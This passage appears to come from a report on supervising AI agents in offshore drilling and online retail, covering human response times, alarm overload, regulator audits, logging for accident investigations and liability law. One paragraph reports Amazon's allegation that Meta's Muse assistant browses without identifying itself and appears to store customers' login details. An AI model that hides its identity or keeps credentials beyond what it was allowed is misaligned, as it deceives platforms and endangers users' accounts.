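Suppose a wrong set-point does damage after 90 seconds. The alarm sounds after 20 seconds, the supervisor needs another 60 to work out what is wrong, and the correction takes 30 more to have an effect. The correction therefore works at 110 seconds, 20 seconds after the damage. The company has a supervisor on its organisation chart, but that person cannot act in time to prevent the damage.

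An alarm after 5 seconds would not solve the problem, because the total would still be 95 seconds. A separate gauge that cuts the diagnosis to 30 seconds would reduce the total to 80. The company could also limit how fast the agent changes the set-point, so that harm takes longer to develop, or install a protection layer that acts without a person.

An average response time of 80 seconds is still not good enough. If response times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the supervisor is too late in 31% of cases. To be late only one time in ten, the supervisor would need about 106 seconds before harm occurs. A company should therefore time several people in realistic drills, both day and night, and design for the slow responses.

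### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they could not automate. Operators have to take over when the process behaves unusually, which takes more skill than routine control, but they have had less practice at it. They also have to monitor a system that hardly ever fails, and people are bad at watching a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

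If a driller used to control the bit for 1,000 hours a year and an agent takes over 99% of that time, the driller is left with 10 hours. Those are probably the hours the agent could not handle, so the driller gets no practice under easy conditions.

People also check automation less once they trust it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator in which they steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges that an automatic system also monitored. They caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults in both conditions. Supervisors are therefore most likely to miss faults when the automation's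 reliability has been constant and they have other work to do.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied a setting closer to a factory control room. Their 24 participants controlled a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Many accepted its diagnoses without checking all the relevant readings, and those who followed a false diagnosis had checked especially little. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but the training did not eliminate the problem. A plant's drills should therefore include wrong advice from the agent as well as broken equipment.

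Both experiments were small and took place in laboratories. The evidence on drilling comes mostly from interviews and audits. Aalberg and Johnsen, who interviewed people involved in two drilling automation projects, note that few researchers have studied how automation and work affect each other in the petroleum industry. According to a SINTEF study summarised in Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems*, a supervisory role could reduce people's awareness of the situation. The study recommends clear information about the system's state and support for switching from automatic to manual control.

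### How many alarms a person can handle

Every alarm uses some of the supervisor's time, so the time budget depends on how many arrive together. The usual limits come from EEMUA 191, a British industry guideline, and IEC 62682, an international standard. Both treat an average of about one new alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two every ten minutes as the most that one operator can manage. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026), Havtil's review of alarms in drillers' cabins, gives the limits for alarms that stay active for more than 24 hours as 10 in the guideline and 5 in the standard. It points out that these figures come from process plants on land and may not suit a cabin where the crew controls machines.

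On Johan Sverdrup, a large North Sea field that Equinor operates, three people per shift run several linked platforms from one control room. Equinor's own limit is four new alarms every ten minutes. When Havtil audited the control room in January 2026, the rate in normal operation was about six, and it had been above the limit for two years. If the three operators share the alarms evenly, each gets two every ten minutes, which is at the top of the accepted range.

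The surges were much worse. A single event, such as the loss of power from shore, could set off several thousand alarms. Reading 3,000 alarms at five seconds each would take one person more than four hours. Havtil found that staff could not keep track during such events, and Equinor acknowledged in its application for an exemption from its alarm limit that people had missed important alarms because there were so many. To cope, operators often hid repeating alarms, which can also hide one that matters.

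Slow and unreliable displays used up more of the operators' time. Equinor requires a screen to update within one second, but some took several. If a diagnosis needs five screens and each takes four seconds, it takes 15 seconds longer than it would if the screens met the requirement. Operators also could not trust the screen to show whether the flare, which burns off gas, was lit, because an indicator was faulty.

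Automation added to operators' workload on the Johan Sverdrup platform even where it saved time. Equinor had installed One Button Startup, which automatically runs the steps for starting the process plant. Its main sequences often stopped partway, and operators had to find out which ones while handling other tasks. They lost track of the process and chose not to use central parts of the system. Project staff had collected problems and suggestions in a spreadsheet, but nobody transferred them to the platform staff's follow-up system when the project ended. Equinor had not evaluated One Button Startup either.

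*Equinor Johan Sverdrup control room* (2026), published by the regulator Havtil, contains an order of 12 May that gives Equinor until 31 August 2027 to reduce the alarm rate. Until then, Equinor must take temporary measures to protect the operators' ability to respond. Havtil's *Equinor Martin Linge process safety and technical safety* contains a similar order for another field, where Equinor must first build a system for collecting data on alarms that stay active.

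Most drilling contractors could not measure the problem. Embergsrud reviewed 42 drillers' cabins run by ten contractors and found that only about 24% had alarm data. Some cabins had up to five complex control systems, and some had as many as eight for monitoring, with different screens and alarms. No contractor measured alarms from any system except the main drilling control system. A contractor that connects a drilling agent with its own alarms therefore cannot tell how much the agent adds to the driller's total alarm load.

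Most of the few companies that sent data met their own limits for new alarms but exceeded those for alarms that stay active. The companies' limits were also mostly looser than those in the standards. These findings are more mixed than those in *Tilsyn med alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, a set of slides by Embergsrud's colleague Dørum, which states that most companies that track their alarm load exceed their own requirements.

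### Havtil's audit of Vår Energi

Havtil's audit of the oil company Vår Energi shows how a company can rely on its crews to take over without checking that they can. From 10 to 12 December 2025, Havtil examined how Vår Energi assessed the risks of automated drilling and how it qualified, introduced and used the technology. Qualifying a technology means showing that it meets the requirements under the conditions in which crews will use it. The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed three managers, so their findings concern the company's preparation, not drillers' performance.

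Vår Energi expected crews to monitor the automation and step in when necessary. In earlier audits, Havtil had found several situations where automated drilling systems did not present information in a way that let crews step in effectively after a failure. At Vår Energi, Havtil found three breaches of the regulations: in technology qualification, the analyses behind the company's choices, and its handling of known breaches.

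Two of the programs were NOVOS, which carries out sequences of rig operations, and Drilltronics, which adapts operations to conditions in the well. Vår Energi regarded both as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere, and decided it did not need to qualify them. It also did not assess them itself when crews installed and used them. Havtil wrote that the company therefore lacked the information it needed to choose solutions that prevent human error.

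Vår Energi accepted that it had to qualify three other technologies, including pipe with a built-in cable and software that controls the rate of penetration. But it had no qualification procedure and used its general procedure for managing changes. It could show the auditors broad goals, but no specific criteria for the people, the organisation and the equipment. It also could not explain how it would qualify the technologies working together, beyond the usual commissioning and acceptance tests. Its assessments did not clearly show the risk of a major accident. Havtil had discussed these problems with the company in 2024. Vår Energi identified the need for a qualification procedure in 2025 but had not started work on one.

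On 5 February 2026, Havtil (2026) ordered Vår Energi to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technology, and to show through qualification that the technology meets the requirements. The criteria must reflect current conditions of use, and the company must comply before it uses the systems. It had two weeks to present a binding plan. The published notice does not include what Vår Energi has done to meet these deadlines.

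The industry experience that Vår Energi cited was weak evidence, because Equinor, one of the main users of the same NOVOS software, had not finished qualifying it. After a 2022 audit, Havtil told Equinor to draw up criteria for the software, which was then in use on five installations. Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025) describes a September 2025 meeting at which Equinor still rated the technology "ready for first use", although more rigs had installed it or started to use it. In December, Havtil ordered Equinor to complete the demonstration by 1 June 2026, and before any further rig used the software.

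A company that buys a drilling agent should ask for a recorded test of a takeover in the cabin where its drillers will work. Years of use on other rigs may show that the software works there, but not that a particular crew, with its own screens, alarms and training, can take over when the software fails.

### The same faults in other audits

Havtil has found similar faults for years. Havtil's *Equinor og Transocean well planning and automated drilling control Transocean Enabler* covers a 2021 audit, and its *Equinor/KCA Deutag* covers the 2022 audit that led to the first NOVOS order. Gulf Oil and Gas' *Equinor* (2024) reproduces Havtil's notice about Statfjord B, where onshore and offshore staff share the monitoring and control of drilling.

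| Audit | Main breaches that affect supervision |
|---|---|
| Transocean Enabler, October 2021 | Competence, procedures, workplace organisation, alarms |
| Askepott, March–April 2022 | Qualification, screens and controls, alarms, work processes |
| Statfjord B, November 2023 | Information, responsibilities and authority, competence |
| Vår Energi, December 2025 | Qualification, analyses, handling of known breaches |
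| Johan Sverdrup, January 2026 | Alarms, screens and controls, analyses, evaluation of automation |
| Valemon, March 2026 | Alarms, screens and controls, documentation |

In a 2024 analysis of Havtil's audits of automated well systems, Bergh and colleagues also found recurring faults in organisation, documentation, interfaces, alarms and training. SINTEF (2025) quotes their conclusion that companies pay too little attention to human factors, both when developing and when using technology. Bergh works for Havtil and was in the Askepott audit team, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, so the analysis is not an outside check on the audits.

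Companies often study a workplace when they design it but not when they later automate it. Only 13 of the 42 drillers' cabins in Embergsrud's review had a human factors analysis done during operation. Johan Sverdrup's cabin got the automation systems NOVOS and Drilltronics in 2019 without such an analysis, and a 2025 study of the cabin hardly considered them. On fixed platforms, where the oil company owns the drilling equipment and a contractor runs it, Embergsrud suspects that neither side was sure who was responsible.

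These audits show that the companies broke rules, but not how many accidents resulted. The contractors in Embergsrud's review reported few incidents directly linked to alarms, although staff sometimes missed alarms during surges. Havtil chooses which companies and systems to examine in depth, so the breaches in the table don't show how common such faults are across the industry. The review of drillers' cabins is better evidence on that point because it covered every cabin on the Norwegian shelf.

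### One supervisor for several sites

Valemon, a North Sea gas platform, normally has nobody on board. Staff run it from an onshore control room in Bergen, and a maintenance crew spends two weeks out of every six on the platform. The same staff monitor Hywind Tampen, a floating wind farm with 11 turbines that supplies power to other platforms. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) reports five non-conformities from an audit in March 2026.

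The platform and the wind farm had separate screens and alarm systems, and different parts of Equinor looked after them. Nobody had counted the alarms from both systems together, so Equinor did not know the total load on the staff. The operators were not involved in the work on the wind farm's alarm system, although they found some of its messages unclear.

The platform information on the screens was also out of date, because Equinor had not corrected it after the neighbouring Heimdal platform was removed. Blocks on safety functions connected with Heimdal had stayed active since 2023. Some automatic sequences needed changes that Equinor and its supplier did not have the staff to make, so operators worked around parts of the system. For several years, Equinor had bypassed a low-pressure shutdown on the water-injection system because lower flow had brought the normal pressure close to the shutdown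 limit. The bypass prevented frequent stops, but Equinor had not assessed whether the shutdown was still necessary or would work better with a new limit.

The remaining breaches concerned the follow-up of safety functions, technical documents and a firewater system that responded too slowly in three areas. Equinor had until 19 June to explain how it would deal with the findings, according to Offshore magazine. Offshore Energy's *Safety body looks into Statoil’s Valemon control room solution* reports that an earlier audit of the control room found no breaches. A control room can therefore pass an audit when it is new and become inadequate as the equipment and the staff's duties change.

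Sharing one supervisor among several sites saves money when problems are rare and come one at a time. Suppose each site needs the supervisor's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. With two sites, when one needs attention, there is a 5% chance that the other does too. With ten sites, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs attention is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A storm, a power cut or a faulty software update can affect all ten at once, so the real figure may be higher. Before adding a site, the company should test whether the supervisor can handle two emergencies at once, or have a second person ready to take one.

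A remote supervisor is away from fires, gas and moving pipe, and can have specialists in the next room. But the data may arrive late or not at all, and the supervisor cannot hear an unusual noise or close a stuck valve by hand. At Valemon, a team from another platform flies in by helicopter for simple maintenance and resets while the platform is empty. Such a team cannot arrive in time if someone has to act within 90 seconds, so the equipment has to reach a safe state by itself when the connection fails. Remote control therefore suits processes that can shut down safely without anyone there. The company should keep a trained driller on the rig if stopping the pumps may let gas into the well.

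### Approval, veto and regular practice

People who oversee agents often want approval before anything physical changes. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten practitioners and experts and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. One practitioner said that if an agent is going to change settings on machinery, "there has to be a human validation". In the survey, 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical", while 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent "critical" or "highly critical". The percentages use different cut-offs, so they do not show that executives prefer the safeguards. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their participants represent company oversight staff more than people who run machines.

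Approval is most useful for rare, large changes, because the supervisor has time to check each one against a separate reading. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that with more automation, people did better in routine work but worse when the automation failed. The decline was clearest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. A company can reduce this risk by having the supervisor make a judgement before seeing the agent's proposal, at least for a sample of decisions. With a veto, the supervisor needs enough time to notice and judge each change before the agent applies it. If a drilling agent applies each change after 30 seconds unless the driller refuses, a driller who needs 20 seconds to notice the announcement and 60 to judge it will be too late.

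Drillers on Johan Sverdrup described NOVOS as useful but complex. They had to set many parameters before starting it, and some settings depended on preference and experience. The first users had taken a course from the supplier, but later users learned on the job, and several new people had no experience with the system. Havtil listed the training as a point for improvement, the term it uses when it suspects a breach but lacks enough information to prove one. On-the-job training prepares people especially poorly to take over, because a trainee may spend weeks beside an agent that never fails. Embergsrud found that few drilling contractors have their own simulators for internal training.

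Regular manual control maintains drillers' basic skills and adds less rig time than might be expected. In SLB's campaign of 12 wells, autonomous drilling was 48% faster than manual drilling. If that figure holds, the agent would take about 41 minutes to drill what a driller covers by hand in an hour, so an hour of practice adds roughly 19 minutes of rig time. The driller should practise in well-understood rock with the usual protection in place. Crews can't safely practise handling a kick on a live well, so they need a simulator for that, including cases in which the agent masks the problem or hands over with a valve in the wrong position.

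Workers can also point out problems that designers miss, but only if the company asks them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a conference presentation by Bergh, reports Havtil's observations that companies introducing AI involve users and worker representatives too little and assume that people will always intervene if the AI fails. On Johan Sverdrup, the staff who had struggled with One Button Startup did not know that Equinor was developing new automatic sequences for well barriers. A trial with those operators could have shown where the sequences were likely to confuse people.

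### Supervising a recommender

A recommender makes too many decisions for people to approve each one. If a shop shows a million ranked pages a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the shop would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours each. But a bad ranking usually takes days or weeks to do harm, so the supervisor has time to review samples and have the shop stop selling a product when something is wrong.

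A random sample finds common faults quickly. If one page in 200 promotes an unsuitable product, a reviewer can check 600 pages in five hours and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a dangerous heater appears on only one page in 100,000, the same chance requires checking 300,000 pages, which takes 2,500 hours. The retailer should therefore add a second sample aimed at the likely dangers, such as new electrical goods, products that have risen quickly in the ranking and anything with complaints about smoke or injury. Reviewers need to see the complaints and returns as well as the recommender's score.

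When a reviewer finds such a product, the stop has to hide its page, block new orders from purchasing agents, hold parcels already in the warehouse and cancel the automatic reorder. If the heater sells 400 units a day, a stop after three days leaves 1,200 in customers' homes, and one after three weeks leaves 8,400. If the reviewer has to persuade the manager responsible for the heater's sales first, the stop comes days later, so the company should let the reviewer stop sales at once and have the manager argue for restarting them.

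## Establishing what happened and who is liable

When an agent damages a well or orders the wrong goods, investigators first work out which decision caused the loss. Contracts, courts and insurers then determine who pays. If the records are poor, the blame tends to fall on the last person who operated the system.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose a drilling agent raises the weight on bit from 30,000 to 34,000 lbf shortly before an accident. An investigator would need these records:

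| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Readings as the agent received them, including gaps | Whether the gauge or the agent was wrong |
| Version of the model, its settings and its instructions | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Limits in force, and who set them | Whether the drilling team had approved a weight of 34,000 lbf |
| The command, and the controller's confirmation | Whether the equipment did what the agent asked |
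| Approvals and vetoes, with what the screen showed | Whether the supervisor could have known better |
| Overrides and handovers | Who had control at each moment |

The log has to keep the readings the agent originally received because a plant database may later fill in missing values or correct units of measurement. An investigator who sees only the corrected figures will wonder why the agent ignored them.

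The clocks that timestamp the agent's commands and the driller's actions also have to agree. If the agent sends a command at 03:12:00 and the driller takes control at 03:12:20, but the agent's clock is 30 seconds fast, the command will be logged at 03:12:30 and the agent will appear to have overruled the driller.

The company that keeps the log may be the one at fault, so others need a way to tell whether anybody has altered it. One method gives each record *r*ᵢ a fingerprint

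*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing one record changes all the later fingerprints. Another company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, or the log's owner could change a record and recompute the rest.

For an LLM agent, the log must also include the text the model received, each tool call and each reply. Running the model again may not reproduce the decision because of the model's built-in randomness. The model's own explanation can't replace these records because it may not describe what led to the command.

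Finally, the agent needs its own login. If it uses the driller's, the log will show that the driller raised the weight.

### How a record can blame the wrong person

In October 2012, a connection failed at the post office in Lepton, Yorkshire. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, automatically reversed a customer's phone-bill payment of £76.09, and the standard log showed the reversal under the postmaster's login. The Post Office charged him for the money, although he denied reversing anything. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, looked into the case in 2013 and learned that Horizon had made the reversal, which only a fuller log made clear. She warned that the Post Office was using the standard logs as evidence in court.

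The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using data from Horizon, its conventional accounting software. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that staff of its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. An AI agent that acts under a person's login creates the same problem, because the records may not show whether the person or the agent made a change.

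In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for a failure can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators' indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A log that records commands without recording whether they were carried out would mislead an investigator in the same way.

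People sometimes blame the machine more than the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge fatal crashes in which a driver and a car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the driver or the car. They blamed the car less when both had made mistakes.

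Another objection is that the person may really have been careless. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her only task, though it was one that people are known to do badly and Uber had assigned it to her. Elish's idea explains why Uber's role received less attention in the criminal case, but it does not excuse the driver's failure.

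The idea is also a better guide to who loses a job or faces prosecution than to who pays damages, since employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A company that wants to treat its supervisor fairly can compare the log with the time budget from the previous section to see whether anyone could have acted in time.

### An invented accident and four companies

An operating company hires a drilling contractor, which owns the rig and employs the driller. The operating company also hires a service company to run the drilling agent. The service company licenses the software from a supplier.

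At 02:00 the supplier installs an update. The old version stopped optimising when the reading for returning mud was missing, but the new one reuses the last value. At 03:10 the flow meter fails. Gas enters the well and the bit speeds up. The agent scores this as an improvement, so it keeps drilling. At 03:22 the driller notices the mud tank levels rising and takes control. Two minutes later, gas reaches the rig and catches fire, burning the driller.

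If the log contains only handovers, it shows that the driller took control at 03:22 and that the rig was on fire at 03:24. With the full log, investigators can see the update, the missing reading and the 12 minutes in which the agent drilled on without valid data. They can then look at what each company did:

| Company | Part in the accident | Its own loss | Share if a court divides the loss by fault |
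|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Approved an agent without requiring it to stop when flow data fails | $45 million for the well | 20%, or $12 million |
| Drilling contractor | Left the tank alarm switched off | $14 million for the rig and the driller's injury | 15%, or $9 million |
| Service company | Ran the update without testing it | $1 million for tools in the hole | 25%, or $15 million |
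| Software supplier | Changed how the agent treats missing data and told nobody | Nothing | 40%, or $24 million |

### Knock-for-knock contracts

Oil and gas contracts, especially offshore, often include "knock-for-knock" indemnities, under which each company pays for injuries to its own staff and damage to its own property, whoever was at fault. The operating company commonly also takes on the cost of a blowout and of pollution from the well. Under these terms, the supplier in the example would pay nothing.

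With indemnities in their drilling contracts, companies avoid years of argument about fault and don't each have to insure the same rig. Courts may enforce these indemnities even after serious misconduct. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a US federal judge held that BP had to cover other people's claims against the rig's owner, Transocean, for pollution from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. The indemnity did not extend to punitive damages or civil penalties. Some contracts exclude gross negligence, and Texas and Louisiana restrict indemnities for a company's own negligence in oilfield work.

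The effect of knock-for-knock on safety depends on who can prevent the accident. Suppose testing every update would cost the supplier $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of this accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The four companies together would save an average of 0.005 × $60 million, or $300,000 a year, so the tests are worth doing. If the supplier had to pay $24 million after an accident, the tests would save it an average of $120,000 a year, more than they cost, and it would run them, but under knock-for-knock they would save it nothing.

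The operating company, by contrast, gains more from the tests under knock-for-knock. They would save it $225,000 a year, compared with $60,000 if courts divided the loss by fault, so it has good reason to pay the supplier $100,000 to run them. This works only if the operating company can check that the supplier ran them, so the contract should give it the results, advance notice of each update and access to the log.

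Knock-for-knock can also leave a supplier more exposed than it expects. The indemnities protect only the companies that the contracts name or describe, and a software firm two steps down the chain may not be among them. The drilling contractor could then sue the software firm for the damaged rig. A cap in the software licence that limits the firm's liability to a year's fees would bind the service company that signed it, but usually not the drilling contractor. A supplier that knows it is exposed in this way has a much stronger reason to test its updates.

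### Negligence and defective products

The driller signed none of these contracts. Compensation normally comes first from the employer or its insurer, but the driller may also be able to sue the other companies. If the driller wins against the supplier and the indemnities extend through the whole chain of contracts, the supplier can pass the cost back to the drilling contractor.

To win a negligence claim, the driller has to show that the supplier owed a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. US courts sometimes use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which makes it careless to omit a precaution when

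*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction. Here *B* is $100,000 and *P* × *L* is $300,000, so the supplier should have tested the update. Outside an invented example, nobody knows *P* so exactly, and the supplier holds most of the evidence about it.

In a product liability claim, the driller has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the alleged defect is in the design, though, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which raises many of the same questions as a dispute over carelessness. The driller has a strong answer here, because the supplier's previous version stopped when the data failed.

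A US court is less certain to treat the software as a product. Courts traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and an agent that runs in the cloud looks more like a service. Some courts have begun to give that distinction less weight. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the maker of a chatbot app go ahead, but only as far as it concerned the app's design. If the supplier's code came built into a pump controller, the driller could sue over the controller, which is a physical product.

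Neither route helps much with purely financial losses. A retailer whose agent orders 720 surplus kettles has suffered no injury or property damage, so its claim against the software supplier depends almost entirely on their contract.

### The new EU directive

The European Union settled whether software is a product in Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud, unless it is free and open-source and nobody supplies it commercially. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault. Covington (2025), the law firm behind that publication, expects more claims, partly because people can claim compensation for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

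Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. That defence is no longer available if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. In the drilling example, the supplier could not avoid liability by arguing that the software was sound when the service company bought it.

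The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the driller has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- the supplier does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
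- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the case is so technical that proof is still excessively difficult, the driller only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes these presumptions as rebuttable, so the supplier can defeat them with evidence. A good log is therefore also the supplier's best defence if its agent worked properly.

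The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the supplier has. If the supplier never kept a log, it has none to disclose, and the driller would have to rely on the other presumptions. An operating company should therefore specify in the contract what the supplier must log. The contract should also say how long the supplier must keep the log, because claims can generally be brought for ten years after the product went on sale, and for 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

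The directive protects only people and excludes property they use solely for work. The driller can claim for the burns, and a customer can claim if an unsafe heater burns down the kitchen, but the drilling contractor can't use the directive to recover the cost of the rig. A supplier can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, though companies may agree among themselves who ultimately pays.

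Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes a correction to the new directive's start date. The directive now covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, which includes those supplied on the 9th. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and many summaries give a start date that is slightly too late. An agent that a company bought earlier stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

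All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, the first state adopted its law only around the start of 2026, 11 months before the deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in mid-2026 that many states were making no progress. Delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A company that sells in several countries should check the law in each one.

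### Amazon's duties for other sellers' goods

A company may use a recommender to promote goods that it neither makes nor owns. In the Fulfilled by Amazon programme, other companies sell the goods while Amazon stores and ships them. In July 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided unanimously that this makes Amazon a "distributor" that is legally responsible for recalls. In a passage quoted by Consumer Reports, the commission cited Amazon's "extensive control" over such products, from pricing and payment to delivery and refunds.

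Amazon (2025) challenged the decision in court, accusing the commission of expanding its authority by suing one company instead of making a general rule. It also noted that the acting chairman had admitted the law was not perfectly clear. According to the CPSC, a federal court in Maryland dismissed the challenge on 24 November 2026. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports Amazon's response that it had already carried out many of the required remedies and was reviewing its options.

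The commission based Amazon's duty on its handling of the goods, so a marketplace can't avoid that duty by showing that its ranking software was neutral. The ruling concerns recalls and does not decide whether an injured customer can claim damages, a question on which state courts have disagreed. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California court allowed a claim over a laptop battery that another company sold through the site. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not the seller of other companies' goods because it never owned them.

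### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important case so far on shopping agents concerns who is acting when an agent logs in to an online shop. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

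On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order on 16 March, a day before it would have taken effect, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). It set the order aside on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms on their users' behalf.

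The decision depended on how the agent works. It takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser, on the customer's computer, communicates with Amazon. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that the customer "accesses" Amazon's computers and that the agent is "a tool, not a person". He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

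Smith also said that the court had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers negligence, and that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that make such agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the shop's. A court might therefore rule differently on a purchasing agent that runs wholly on its maker's servers.

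The appeals court refused a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge has since dismissed part of that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

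Amazon is also enforcing its terms directly. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, with a message that access by an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see people's passwords. Constantin notes that the two companies are business partners.

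An agent that shops under the customer's login without identifying itself also leaves the kind of record that misled the Post Office. If it orders 40 kettles, the shop's log will show that the customer ordered them.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

US law has long allowed software to make contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it binds.

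The 1999 act also lets a shopper who types 40 instead of 4 on an automated site undo the order, if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the shopper acts promptly. Because the rule covers errors by the individual, it may not help a shopper whose own agent turned a request for 4 kettles into an order for 40.

Courts elsewhere have also held companies to what their software did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on an exchange led a trading program to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether a mistake had undone the contract, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs were only following their instructions. That approach is harder to apply to an LLM agent, whose maker may not have foreseen anything like the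 trade.

A seller can't easily avoid responsibility for what its agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Retailers' terms usually put the risk on the customer. Amazon's conditions of use, for example, make customers responsible for all activity under their account or password, which covers an agent's activity without mentioning agents. The Ninth Circuit accepted, for hacking law, that the agent is the customer's tool, and this reasoning protected Perplexity from Amazon. If a court also applied it to responsibility under the retailer's terms, customers, including Perplexity's users, would have little defense.

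Customers have some protection. In the EU, people can generally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. In the US, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit-card use, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Whether an agent with permission to spend $50 has apparent authority to spend $500 is unsettled. A business that lets an agent buy from suppliers usually has neither protection, so its spending cap matters more than its legal position. It can also agree in advance with its main suppliers that an order above a certain size isn't binding until a named employee confirms it.

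### Does existing law leave gaps?

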